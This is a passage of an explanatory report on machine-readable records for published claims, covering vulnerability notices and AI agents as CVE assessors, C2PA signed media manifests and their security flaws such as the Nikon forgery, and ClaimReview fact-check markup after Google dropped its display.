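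An empty list of vulnerabilities from a scanner, like a missing notice, doesn't show that software is free of known flaws. In *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners*, Rosso, Jaffar and colleagues (2026) tested seven scanners on 16 specially written SBOMs. Several scanners failed to look up components in valid files and gave no warning.

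### AI agents as assessors

Scanners mostly match names and versions, but deciding whether flawed code can run requires reading the program. Shi and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do this. They gave each agent a project's source code, a CVE number, web access and ten minutes. The agent had to choose between "affected" and four reasons for "not affected", adapted from CISA's list: the code is absent, the code is unreachable, or an attack would need a configuration or an environment that the project does not use. The table shows averages over three runs for five of the nine models.

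| Model | Correct status | Correct status and reason | Affected projects it caught | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 78.2% | 72.7% | $1.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.4% | 76.4% | 87.9% | $0.60 |
| GLM-5.1 | 84.4% | 74.7% | 68.2% | $0.10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0% | 76.0% | 68.2% | $0.08 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 71.1% | 59.1% | 54.6% | $0.04 |

The first column makes the models look better than they are, because a program that always answered "not affected" would score 70.7%. Even so, the stronger agents did far better than ordinary scanners. Trivy got 38.7% of the cases right and OSV-Scanner 33.3%, and only about a quarter of their alarms were correct.

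Of the two leading models, GPT-5.5 raised few false alarms but missed about 6 of the 22 affected projects, while Claude Opus 4.6 missed about 3 but roughly a quarter of its alarms were false. A clinic would probably prefer more false alarms, which take up staff time, to more missed flaws, which may let in an attacker. These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

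Some of GPT-5.5's wrong reasons were defensible. In five cases it answered that an attack would need a special configuration, when the official answer was that the code was unreachable. On review, the researchers found that both explanations fitted four of the five, because the default configuration made the code unreachable. A rule about which reason takes precedence had decided the official answer. The human experts also had trouble with the categories. When five of them independently labelled the same 15 cases, their agreement was 0.667 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they had to meet to align their criteria.

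The agents could also answer "uncertain", but the benchmark counted that as a failure. This makes sense for a test where every case has a known answer, but in a real notice, "under investigation" would often be the right status for an agent that could not tell.

### What a record for claims could borrow

Much of this would work outside software. If an article cited the faulty bus dataset only for the number of sensors in the city, the newspaper could mark the article "not affected" and give the reason. The article with the 18% figure could be marked "under investigation" until the council's analysts redid the calculation. If notices used a small fixed vocabulary, software could sort thousands of them, provided authors had a rule for when two reasons applied.

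The required reason and the named issuer matter most for "not affected", because the newspaper, like Northgate, would be judging its own work. Readers can check the reason and allow for the issuer's interests. The "under investigation" status lets the newspaper say that it doesn't yet know, instead of guessing or keeping quiet. The newspaper could also use it to put off awkward questions, since CISA expects an update but sets no deadline. The date on the notice helps readers notice such delays. An issuer can renew the date to confirm that an unchanged notice still holds, so a reader who sees "under investigation" with a date eight months old may suspect that the issuer has stopped looking into the question.

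## C2PA and signed records of how media were made

C2PA, the standard for signed media records, is named after the group that publishes it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The record for one file is called a manifest, and the public sees manifests under the brand name Content Credentials, often behind a small "cr" icon. The coalition's steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony, according to IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body.

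### One photograph from camera to news site

Suppose the newspaper in the bus-lane story sends a photographer to Mill Road, where eleven buses are standing nose to tail in the new lane. Her camera supports C2PA. When she presses the shutter, the camera builds a manifest, following C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), the coalition's specification:

1. The camera writes assertions, which are labelled statements about the file. They include the make of the camera, a thumbnail and an "action" recording that a camera created the picture. A generative AI model would have to record itself as the source here.
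2. It computes a hash of the image and stores it as another assertion. The specification calls this a hard binding, because it ties the manifest to exactly this file. The manifest sits inside the file, so the hash has to skip the bytes that hold it.
3. It lists the assertions, with a hash of each, in what the specification calls a claim. A C2PA claim is a signed list, not a claim in the ordinary sense of a statement about the world.
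4. It signs the C2PA claim with a secret key and adds a certificate, a digital document in which a recognised authority confirms who or what holds that key.

The signature covers the list, which covers every assertion, including one that covers the picture, so a change to any of them after signing causes a mismatch. A timestamp from an independent authority can also show that the signature existed by a certain time. A camera may be unable to reach that authority when it takes a picture, so Sony's *Digital signature function* describes an option that adds the timestamp when the photographer uploads the picture.

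The picture editor crops and brightens the photo. Her editing program copies the camera's manifest into the new file and adds its own manifest, which lists the original photo as an ingredient. The newspaper's publishing system does the same when it shrinks the picture for phones.

| | Camera | Editing program | Publishing system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions recorded | created | opened, cropped, brightened | opened, resized, published |
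| Earlier manifests kept | none | the camera's | the camera's and the editing program's |
| What the hash matches | the original photo | the cropped photo | the small photo on the site |
| Holder of the certificate | the camera | the editing program | the publishing system |

Readers can check less of the camera's manifest than of the newest one. Their software can confirm that nobody altered the camera's manifest, but the hash in it matches only the original photo, which readers don't have. They therefore rely on the editing program's record that the cropped picture came from that photo.

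The specification handles missing information more carefully than most SBOM tools do. If the editor had pasted in a map with no manifest, a validator (software that checks manifests) would report an ingredient of unknown provenance. A list of edits can include a flag showing whether it is complete, and C2PA now recommends that every list have one. A later tool may remove an assertion from an ingredient's manifest, such as the photographer's location, but it must record what kind of information it removed. It may not remove the list of edits or the hash.

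A C2PA claim also separates "created" assertions from "gathered" ones, which the signing tool collected from elsewhere. The created ones count as the signer's own statements, according to *Writing assertions and actions* by the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that Adobe founded to promote the standard. A record for published claims could use the same distinction to show that the newspaper vouches for its statement "we took the 18% from this report", but not necessarily for everything in the report.

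### The trust list and the publisher's name

A validator sorts manifests into three grades. A manifest is "well-formed" if its structure follows the rules. It is "valid" if, in addition, the signature matches and the certificate had neither expired nor been revoked. Anyone can make a certificate, so the top grade, "trusted", also requires one from an authority on a list the validator accepts, by default the C2PA Trust List. Separately, the validator computes the picture's hash and compares it with the one in the newest manifest.

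The maker of a camera or program must go through the coalition's conformance programme to get a certificate under this list. The glossary of *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes the programme as a formal certification that products follow the specification.

The certificates on the C2PA list belong to hardware and software. Early versions of the standard also had fields for people and organisations, but version 2.0 removed them in January 2024. In the example, the manifests identify the newspaper's publishing system but not necessarily the newspaper. A separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), defines an identity assertion for this purpose, in which the newspaper signs selected assertions with its own certificate. CAWG's *Identity Assertion* treats this signature as a trust signal independent of the tool's.

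IPTC keeps a list of news publishers whose identity it has verified, and validators that follow CAWG's rules must support that list. IPTC confirms that an organisation publishes news but does not judge the quality of that news. A certificate costs between hundreds and a few thousand dollars or euros a year, though most of the expense comes from integrating signing into a newsroom's systems. As of July 2026, IPTC knew of built-in support for the identity assertion in only one of the seven conformant newsroom products it listed.

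### Recovering a lost manifest

Manifests get lost easily. The survey *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists screenshots, re-encoding and most upload routes among the causes. IPTC describes C2PA data as "removable by design", because many tools have legitimate reasons to delete metadata.

The remedy is a soft binding, which depends on how the picture looks rather than on its exact bytes. One kind is a fingerprint, a set of features that software computes from the picture and looks up in a registry. The other is an invisible watermark, an identifier hidden in the pixels. If a reader posts a screenshot of the bus photo, a validator could read the watermark, find the manifest in an online database and show it.

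These methods can survive cropping, rotation and changes of colour, but they are statistical and sometimes match the wrong picture or miss the right one. IPTC suggests storing a thumbnail with each manifest so that people can check the match. Watermarking systems are mostly proprietary, because anyone who knows the method can remove or imitate the mark. A validator has to query each registered vendor's system separately, and somebody has to pay for the databases.

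Attackers can also exploit the looser link by crafting a picture whose fingerprint matches a genuine picture's, so that it inherits that picture's history, according to a security analysis cited in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026). The analysis also describes attackers who strip a manifest and attach another with altered assertions.

### Plain text

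Most published claims are text, but C2PA was late to support plain text. Version 2.3, from January 2026, added a way to hide a manifest in a run of invisible Unicode characters. Somebody who copies the bus-lane article into an email also copies the manifest. To check the text, a validator removes the invisible characters, puts the rest into a standard form and hashes the result. If somebody copies only two paragraphs, the check fails, and the validator should report, if it can, that the text seems to be a fragment.

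The current version, 2.4, has three methods for text, according to the *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. One uses the invisible characters, another puts the manifest in a comment block, as in program code, and the third uses a web page's code. The specification reserves the invisible characters for cases where nothing else is feasible, according to the documentation of the programming library *c2pa_unstructured_text*. A January 2026 document in the files of the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard for digital characters, argues that this use of the invisible characters breaks Unicode's rules, although the characters themselves are valid.

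C2PA can also attach an assertion to part of a document. One example in the specification marks a paragraph of a Word file as edited by an AI assistant, and another marks a span of characters in a PDF. The council could use this to point to the sentence in its report that contains the 18% figure. It would still need an assertion that contains useful information about that sentence, because the standard ones describe how a file was made.

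### What a valid manifest proves

A month after the photographer's visit, a campaign group reposts her picture with the caption "Every morning in the new bus lanes". The buses were actually queuing because a water main had burst, but the manifest is intact and every check succeeds.

| Statement | Support from a trusted manifest with a matching hash |
|---|---|
| Nobody has changed the hashed part of the file since the last signature | Strong, if the signing key is safe |
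| The signing tool holds a certificate from a listed authority | Strong |
| A camera took the picture and somebody cropped it | The tools recorded this, and the reader has to trust them |
| The newspaper published the picture | None, unless there is also a valid identity assertion |
| The new lanes cause queues like this every morning | None |
| Nobody disputes the caption | None |

The campaign group did not have to change the file, because a caption on a social network is usually separate from the picture. Putting the caption inside the signed record, which CAWG's metadata assertion allows, would help with this trick. It would not help if the newspaper itself had misunderstood the scene and signed a false caption.

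A water engineer who recognises the street has no place in the C2PA standard to record an objection. The specification's chapter on standard assertions covers hashes, thumbnails, edits, ingredients, timestamps, certificate status and fonts, but it has no assertion for a fact-check or a dispute.

The first version of C2PA came closer. It included an example that rated the statement "The world is flat" as false, written in ClaimReview, the markup fact-checkers use. The software *s2pa 0.1.0* still contains the example. Version 2.0 of C2PA removed the Schema.org assertions, which included ClaimReview, along with the fields for naming people.

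Restoring that field would help the engineer only a little, because the campaign group is unlikely to add her objection. The specification lets organisations define their own assertions, and it has an "update manifest" for adding information without changing the picture. In principle, she could download the photo, write an assertion about the burst main and sign it with a suitable tool. But her objection would then be only in her copy, and ordinary validators could not interpret it. The registries that recover lost manifests from a fingerprint are already outside the file, so they could be a starting point for the separate list of disputes that a claim record needs.

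### How many files have a manifest

The coalition has more than 400 members besides its steering committee. In July 2026, C2PA announced that TikTok was joining the committee. The Content Authenticity Initiative reports more than 6,000 members of its own in *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*. Leica, Nikon, Canon and Sony have sold cameras that can sign pictures, and Google's Pixel phones can sign them too. OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft sign what their AI tools generate, and France Télévisions signs its daily news broadcast.

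Hardly any of these signed records reach people who read the news. IPTC's Metawatch project regularly downloads images from news sites and checks them for manifests. Its crawl of 1 July 2026 found manifests in 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%), up from 0.09% in May, according to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*. Four of the 15 came from IPTC's own website. In all, 13 passed validation, one had changed after signing and one had an expired certificate.

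OpenAI had signed six of the 15, IPTC four, Adobe three and Canva, a design program, two. No camera maker had signed any, although an Adobe manifest can contain a camera's manifest as an ingredient. A reader who found a manifest on these sites was therefore more likely to learn that a picture came from OpenAI than from a camera. The crawl covers only pictures as published, so it misses newsrooms that sign pictures and then lose the manifests in their publishing systems. IPTC warns publishers that this will happen unless they configure those systems to keep the data.

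Social networks mainly use manifests to label AI-generated material. In March 2026 Indicator, a publication about digital deception, tested how well they do this, and IPTC summarised the results. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled all the images and videos from OpenAI's models. LinkedIn also recognised everything from Google, but Pinterest missed Google's material because Google and OpenAI use different versions of C2PA. Meta's image generator puts its notice in an ordinary metadata field rather than a manifest. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some of those images, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube recognised none. Instagram seems to ignore C2PA, although Meta sits on the coalition's steering committee. IPTC's managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that the platforms have the talent and "simply need the will to prioritize it".

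A platform can read a manifest without passing it on. LinkedIn shows the "cr" icon and a summary but strips the manifest from the image it displays, so users cannot check that image themselves. Elsewhere, most people see no provenance information unless they install a browser extension.

### Laws on labelling AI-generated media

Legislators are supplying some of the missing incentive. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form, starting on 2 August 2026 under the Act as adopted in 2024. The Act does not prescribe C2PA, but the accompanying code of practice recommends using signed metadata and watermarks together, according to IPTC. Google already does this with its images, and OpenAI has announced that it will.

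California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, applies in stages. From 2 August 2026, large providers of generative AI must include hidden provenance data in the content their systems produce. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must look for provenance data that follow a widely adopted standard, show users what they find, and not knowingly strip the data. Makers of cameras and other recording devices must let users include provenance data in their recordings, starting with devices produced in 2028. The duty on platforms could matter most for C2PA, because so many manifests are lost there.

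Both laws are mainly about whether AI made something. Neither would do anything about the bus photo, a real picture with a false caption.

### The Nikon flaw

In September 2025 the photographer Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III would sign pictures it had not taken. The camera's multiple exposure mode, which combines several shots into one, accepted an unsigned picture as one of the exposures, and the camera signed the result as its own. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) suggested the easy fix of making the mode reject unsigned pictures or leave its results unsigned.

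Horshack then used AI to generate a picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, converted it to Nikon's file format and passed it through the same mode. The camera signed an exact digital copy of the picture, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). The false assertion carried a genuine signature, which Horshack obtained without breaking the cryptography.

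Nikon suspended the service, but this only stopped new users from installing certificates. People who already had one could keep signing as long as they did not connect the camera to Nikon's online service. Nikon then announced that it would revoke every C2PA certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Revoking a certificate affects everything a camera has signed with it, including real pictures taken by honest photographers.

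Revocation also works only if validators check for it. heise online's *Photo news* reported that some test sites still accepted the forged images. Months after Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, 2026) gave the forgery to two validators that had passed the conformance programme. Adobe's reported a valid signature, the other reported an invalid one, and neither mentioned the revocation.

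### Other weaknesses, and the replies

Golaszewski's team, which includes a researcher at the US National Security Agency, examined versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the specification, several validators and the conformance programme. They concluded that C2PA does not achieve its own security goals and that nobody should yet rely on it for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Besides the missing revocation checks, they demonstrated several concrete failures:

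- They replaced the timestamp on a signed image, and validators displayed the new date without any warning. The signed data contain no reference to the timestamp, so the swap breaks nothing.
- They changed the location in a photo from a Pixel 10 Pro. The phone leaves the location out of the hash so that people can delete it later for privacy, and a conforming validator displayed the false location.
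- An image from a pilot project of Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Expired certificates are part of the reason for such failures. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

The team also found that the conformance programme relies largely on what companies report about their own products, and that nobody inspects the source code. SBOMs have a similar problem when they include every required field but their component lists have many gaps.

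Revocation checks are optional because the permitted method asks an online service about one certificate at a time, so the service could learn who is looking at what. In its security guidance, C2PA explains that a tool can instead obtain proof of the certificate's status when it signs, and that a trusted timestamp then lets people check the manifest indefinitely. That works if the certificate was sound at the time, but it does not help with a camera like Nikon's, whose flaw came to light only after it had signed the forgery. Golaszewski and colleagues would let validators download whole lists of revoked certificates. They consider this better for privacy, but the specification forbids it.

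IPTC responds that recent versions have fixed the problems in early ones, for example by requiring secure timestamps. It adds that NIST and the intelligence agencies of five countries have reviewed the underlying technology. Golaszewski and colleagues agree that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporate some of their suggestions, but they found that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns. They also tested particular forgeries, which a general review of the technology might miss.

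Part of the dispute is about how C2PA is promoted. Golaszewski's team accuses its promoters of overstating what it delivers, and Rubinlake's *Digital Provenance* cites a RAND commentary with a similar warning about security.

A manifest that records where and when a photographer took a picture could endanger her or her source. C2PA's rules for removing such details are not yet well implemented, so IPTC advises publishers to remove all earlier manifests and sign the picture again with only the information they are willing to vouch for. This protects the photographer but also removes the signed record linking the picture to her camera, so readers have to rely on the publisher's word.

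### How people read the icon and its absence

The icon seems to affect how much people trust what they see. IPTC links to a study of 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and Norway titled *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*. More trust is good for publishers who pay for signing, but less clearly good for readers, who may well also put more trust in the caption under the photo, though a manifest gives them no grounds to do so.

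Patchy labelling creates the opposite risk. Maurice Jakesch, a computational social scientist in Weimar, told Indicator that inconsistent labels could have unexpected effects on trust online. For example, if a platform labels only some AI-generated pictures, users may assume the unlabelled ones are real.

IPTC hopes that a missing manifest will one day be enough to signal that "content might not be trustworthy". This absence inference would be badly wrong at present, because more than 99% of the images in IPTC's own crawl had no manifest. Even if most newsrooms signed their pictures, it would count against photographers who need to stay anonymous and papers that cannot afford to sign theirs. It would also fail for any picture that had passed through a platform that strips manifests. The bus photo, for example, has no manifest when saved from LinkedIn.

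## ClaimReview and the markup of fact-checks

The water engineer who recognised Mill Road could take her objection to a fact-checking organisation. The organisation could then publish an article about the false caption on the bus photo and label its verdict with ClaimReview markup. ClaimReview is part of Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for labelling web page content, which Google, Microsoft and other technology companies sponsor. Google showed these verdicts in its search results for most of the past decade but stopped in 2025.

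### A sample record

Suppose an invented organisation called Figure Check checks the 18% claim after the sensor fault comes to light. It cannot work out how much faster the buses got, so it rates the claim "Unproven". Its record might look like this, with field names from Google's guide for web publishers, *Fact check (ClaimReview) structured data*.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| claimReviewed | New bus lanes cut journey times by 18% | The claim, as the checker summarises it |
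| itemReviewed: author | The city council | Who made the claim |
| itemReviewed: datePublished | 12 March 2026 | When the claim entered public discussion |
| itemReviewed: firstAppearance | Link to the council report | Where the claim first appeared |
| itemReviewed: appearance | Link to the newspaper article | Another place where it appeared |
| author | Figure Check | Who checked the claim |
| url | Link to Figure Check's article | The full fact-check |
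| reviewRating: ratingValue | 3 | The verdict as a number |
| reviewRating: worstRating, bestRating | 1, 5 | The two ends of the scale |
| reviewRating: alternateName | Unproven | The verdict in words |

Google requires only the claim, the verdict in words and the link to the full article. Figure Check could leave out who made the claim and where, and its record would still meet Google's requirements.

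None of the fields that Google supports holds the reason for the verdict, so software that needs Figure Check's reasons has to find them in the article. In a VEX notice, by contrast, an author who marks a product "not affected" has to explain why. The council and the newspaper also have no field in which to reply, so ClaimReview can give a claim a verification status and name the checker, but it can't show that the claimant disputes the verdict.

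### From the fact-checker's page to the reader

Figure Check puts the record in the code of its own article, where search engines find it when they next crawl the page. A journalist who cannot edit the code can fill in a form in Google's Fact Check Markup Tool instead. According to Google, records from the form go to Data Commons, a public data-sharing project, which publishes them as a feed for search engines and researchers.

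Google also runs Fact Check Explorer, a search page where anyone can type in a topic or a politician's words and see the matching fact-checked claims and their verdicts. Google's *Fact Check Tools API* explains that programs can run the same searches through a separate interface.

This process doesn't change the newspaper's article, so people who read about the 18% there won't see Figure Check's verdict unless they look for it or use software that does. One advantage over a C2PA manifest is that the newspaper can't keep the verdict out of the record or delete it later.

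ClaimReview has no digital signature to show who wrote a record. Google relies on control of the website instead. The link to the full article must lead to the same domain as the page with the record, and only people the site's owner has authorised can use the form to label its pages.

### Ten years in Google Search

The Duke Reporters' Lab, a journalism research centre, developed ClaimReview with Google and Schema.org in 2015. In October 2016, Google News introduced a "fact check" tag for articles with the markup (Fortune, 2016). In April 2017, Google extended the tag to its main search results worldwide (Search Engine Roundtable). Bing and Facebook were also using the data by 2019 (Shapiro and Baumgartner, *New Source of ClaimReview Markup for Data Commons Feed*).

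Google seldom published usage figures. In 2019 it reported that fact-checks appeared more than 11 million times a day in search results worldwide and in Google News in five countries, or about 4 billion impressions a year. Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025) quotes this figure. Each impression means that a fact-check appeared in someone's results, whether or not they read it. Google later told the European Union that people there had seen its fact-check displays 120 million times in the first half of 2024. That is about one view for every four residents in six months, so most Europeans would have seen them rarely, if at all.

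On 12 June 2025, Google (2025) announced that it would stop displaying seven kinds of structured data in search results, including ClaimReview and markup for vehicle listings and estimated salaries. Google said that its analysis had found these types "not commonly used in Search" and that the displays no longer gave users much additional value. It said removing them would simplify the results page without changing how pages ranked.

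Fact-checkers learned of Google's decision from an announcement that the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN, 2025) described as "hidden in a developer blog". Clara Jiménez Cruz of the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita complained that Google had neither informed nor consulted the people who had supplied the fact-checks for free (Poynter, 2025). In *Report September 2025* (2025), European fact-checkers added that, as far as they knew, Google had not told the task force for the EU's code of conduct on disinformation either.

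Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, objected that the new display could mislead people because it is an ordinary search result without the verdict, whereas the old one gave both the claim and the verdict. A Google spokesperson called the change a "minor cleanup" that affected very few results and, in the company's tests, made no difference to the pages' traffic. Both accounts could be right, because people who saw the verdict in the search results had less reason to click, so a test that counts clicks would not measure the effect of removing it.

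Google's motives are less clear. Full Fact wrote that it did not know them, but pointed to the race to develop AI and pressure from the US administration. A writer for Indicator who had worked on ClaimReview at Google thought search based on language models had made the change inevitable in some ways, because Google no longer needed publishers to label the claim and the rating. beSpacific's *Google Ends Support For ClaimReview* reproduces the passage. The Indicator writer also noted that Google had repeatedly presented ClaimReview as the centrepiece of its commitment to fact-checking.

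The decision followed an earlier retreat. In January 2025, EFCSN's *Statement on Platforms’ Reduced Commitments to the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) protested that Google had withdrawn from the code's entire chapter on fact-checking. Google said in its report under the code that it had left commitments that were not "relevant, practicable or appropriate for its services". Full Fact has an interest in the matter, because Google's charitable arm funded its technical work from 2019 to 2025. It has since lost that money, and blames Google's wish to please the US government.

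### What still works in late 2026

Google Search no longer shows fact-checkers' verdicts, and in September 2025 Google also removed ClaimReview from the tools that site owners use to test their markup. The schema is open, so fact-checkers can keep publishing records and any other company can use them. Google told Indicator that it would maintain Fact Check Explorer.

Researchers can also still get the data. For *VeriTaS*, Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026) collected about 398,000 records dated from January 2016 through March 2026, using Google's search interface, Data Commons and the fact-checkers' own pages. They plan to add new claims every quarter through at least 2028, but warn that this depends on infrastructure that Google or Data Commons could discontinue.

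Bill Adair, who directs the Duke Reporters' Lab, wants fact-checkers to keep adding the markup so that technology companies are not the only ones with a database of fact-checks. He and Glenn Kessler, who helped develop ClaimReview while at The Washington Post, hope AI systems will use the markup. Some fact-checkers already add it with chatbots in mind.

Rothermel and colleagues found that the number of new ClaimReview records rose until the first quarter of 2025 and then declined. The decline seems to have begun before Google announced in June that it would drop the display, so that loss is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

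### Why so few records rate a claim true

*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent analysis of verdicts. It covers 214,646 records from the Duke Reporters' Lab's database, published by 236 organisations in 51 languages between January 2019 and April 2024, and sorts their ratings into three classes.

| Class | Share of records | Typical ratings |
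|---|---|---|
| False | 76.3% | False, Mostly False, Misleading |
| Not clear | 19.4% | Mixture, Half True, Missing Context |
| True | 4.3% | True, Mostly True |

Fact-checkers have limited time and spend it on claims that look wrong and could do harm. A dull, accurate claim about bus timetables is unlikely to get a record, so these figures don't mean that three-quarters of published claims are false.

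Reading a missing record as approval would therefore be a mistake. Suppose the newspapers in one region publish 10,000 claims in a month, and 500 are false. Fact-checkers examine 20 of the claims and find 16 of them false. Of the 9,980 claims without a record, 484 are false. That is 4.85%, compared with 5% of all the claims, so a reader who finds no record for a claim has learned almost nothing about whether it is true. A browser extension that put a green tick beside every claim without a fact-check would tick 484 of the 500 false ones.

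If an SBOM is complete, readers can infer that the software doesn't contain any component missing from the list. They can never safely infer that a claim is undisputed because it has no ClaimReview verdict, since even careful fact-checkers can't review every published claim.

The skew also affects software that detects a fact-check record but ignores its verdict. If the software treated every checked claim as suspect, it would usually be right, but it would wrongly flag about 9,200 claims in Guo's data that fact-checkers had found true or mostly true.

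Rothermel and colleagues faced the same shortage when they built a test for automated fact-checking. By their stricter standard, which also requires that a claim omit no crucial context, only about 0.3% of the records contained a sound claim. They wanted equal numbers of sound and unsound claims, so they had AI models write corrected versions of false claims to make up the difference.

### Incompatible ratings

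Each fact-checking organisation can use its own rating scale. Rothermel's team found ratings such as "half true", "legend" and "three Pinocchios". *Untrue.News* (2020), which describes a search engine for false stories, gives a standard five-point scale for ClaimReview, from 1 ("False") through 3 ("Half true") to 5 ("True"). Not all fact-checkers follow it, and Google lets them leave the numeric rating blank and never showed it to users.

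Figure Check, for example, gave the 18% figure a 3, the middle of its scale, because it could not decide either way. A program that read only the rating would report the figure as half true, although Figure Check did not reach that conclusion.

Sorting the words into broader classes, as Guo's team did, loses other distinctions. Suppose the buses did get 18% faster, but only on two routes during the morning rush. One fact-checker might call the headline "Misleading" and another "Missing context". They would agree about the facts, yet the first verdict would go into the "False" class and the second into "Not clear".

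Rothermel and colleagues instead split each verdict into four questions:

- Is the picture or video authentic?
- Does the claim put it in the right context?
- Is the claim true?
- Does it leave out anything that would change the reader's impression?

Each answer gets a score from −1 (no) to 1 (yes), with 0 for not enough information. The claim's overall score, which they call integrity, is the lowest of the last three:

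integrity = min(media context, truth, completeness)

The photo of the queuing buses would score close to 1 for authenticity, because it was taken with a camera on Mill Road. With the caption "Every morning in the new bus lanes", it would score close to −1 for context, and therefore also for integrity. The 18% claim would score about 0 for truth, which represents "Unproven" better than 3 out of 5 does.

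A ClaimReview record doesn't contain enough information for this scoring, so four AI models read each full fact-check and the researchers averaged their scores. Human annotators independently scored 204 of the claims. When the researchers reduced the scores to negative, uncertain or positive, the human and AI scores agreed in 97.5% of cases. Software can therefore translate between rating systems fairly reliably if the original article is still online.

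### Matching a claim to an earlier check

A verdict helps a reader only if software can recognise the claim when it appears again. The simplest method is to compare web addresses. If Figure Check's record links to the newspaper article, a program can find the verdict from the article's address. But Rothermel and colleagues found such a link in only 13.3% of records. They used an AI model to look for missing links in the text of the fact-checks, but still discarded more than half of the records at that stage because they could not retrieve a usable original.

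Even a complete set of links would cover only known copies of a claim, so software has to recognise new ones. It must match a politician's announcement that buses are "nearly a fifth quicker", even though that wording shares almost no words with the claim in the record. It must reject a taxi driver's statement that journey times are up 18% since the lanes opened, which shares most of the words but contradicts the claim. It must also reject a statement that correctly gives the 18% figure for another city.

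The claim text in ClaimReview records can be hard to use on its own. Some entries in Rothermel's data gave away the verdict, were not full sentences or began with phrases like "Social media posts claiming". *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes claims that could not be judged from their text alone, such as one about a video of a water jet knocking over a child, where the dataset did not include the video. The paper excludes such claims and claims with pronouns that referred to nothing in the text.

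*Related Fact Checks* (2017), an early work on matching, collected 5,350 fact-checks from 45 sites and built a service to find the ones relevant to a given news article. Google released a similar feature that November, a "Reviewed Claims" column in the panel that described a news publisher. The feature then linked a Washington Post fact-check to a story by the conservative site The Daily Caller about Robert Mueller's investigation team. The story had never made the claim, and Google suspended the feature in January 2018, as Poynter (2018) reported.

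The Daily Caller case shows why a wrong match can be worse than a missed one. A wrong match attributes to a named publisher a falsehood it never published and gives critics a reason to distrust the correct matches too, whereas a missed match only leaves readers without the verdict. A cautious system would link a verdict only to closely matching claims, and so would miss many rewordings.

### Who counts as a fact-checker

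Any publisher can add ClaimReview markup to a page. The taxi drivers' association could publish an article attacking the bus lanes, label it a fact-check and rate the 18% claim 1 out of 5. While Google displayed the verdicts, people had a commercial reason to try this. Search Engine Land's *A deep dive into the fact check structured data* recommended the markup to website owners "if you want to portray yourself as an authority in your space", and said political blogs could use it to pass verdicts on people in government.

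A record can have the right fields and an accurate verdict and still misrepresent what was said, because the checker writes the summary of the claim. The association could summarise an exaggerated version of the council's claim, such as "Bus lanes make every journey 18% faster", and correctly rate it false.

Google's eligibility rules guarded against some of this. A site had to have several pages with the markup, cite primary sources, explain its methods and either publish a corrections policy or let readers report errors. It had to attribute each claim to a specific source outside its own website, and its markup had to agree with the article. Google excluded campaigns, parties and elected officials. The taxi drivers' association is none of these, so Google would have had to judge it by its methods. Google could ignore a site's markup if its staff found that the site had broken the rules.

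Google's rules relied on accreditation by other fact-checkers. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), part of the Poynter Institute, a journalism non-profit, has a code of principles for its signatories, and EFCSN has its own members in Europe. When Google released the Explorer and the form in 2018, it let IFCN decide who could use them first.

Rothermel and colleagues collected records from 848 publishers and kept only those from IFCN signatories and EFCSN members, which removed about 64,000 records, or 16%. Some of the removed records may have come from competent fact-checkers who never applied for accreditation, so 16% is not an estimate of abuse. But a program that accepts every record will take in many verdicts from publishers that no fact-checking network has approved.

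Google applies the same eligibility rules to the Explorer, but software that reads the markup directly from web pages bypasses them. Self-declared fact-checkers have less to gain now that the fact-check display is gone from search results. If chatbots relied on the markup, the incentive would return, and each AI company would have to decide which fact-checkers to trust.

### The supply of fact-checks

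Guo's 214,646 records average about 110 a day worldwide, across all languages and subjects. The organisations in the sample averaged 14 a month each. The markup makes a finished fact-check easier to find, but somebody still has to do the checking, which here means calling the council and examining the sensor data.

The Duke Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* counted 437 active fact-checking projects on 1 June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024 but more than twice the total of about 180 at the end of 2016. In 2025, ten projects opened and more than 30 closed. The Washington Post dropped its Fact Checker column after Kessler left that July.

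Money is a large part of the problem. Three-quarters of the more than 100 fact-checking organisations in an IFCN survey described themselves as financially vulnerable or in crisis, and more than a third had cut staff in the previous year. Meta, which had paid many fact-checkers, ended its US programme in early 2025 in favour of user-written notes. Many of the projects it supports elsewhere were still running in mid-2026, according to *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* (Jacobson, 2026). Peter Erdelyi, a media executive who spoke at the conference, urged fact-checkers to find paying customers, such as insurers who want to monitor misinformation about their business. That might keep some organisations open, but they would increasingly check claims that mattered to a customer, and there may be no customer for a check of a local bus-lane figure.

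## How Community Notes decides which notes to show

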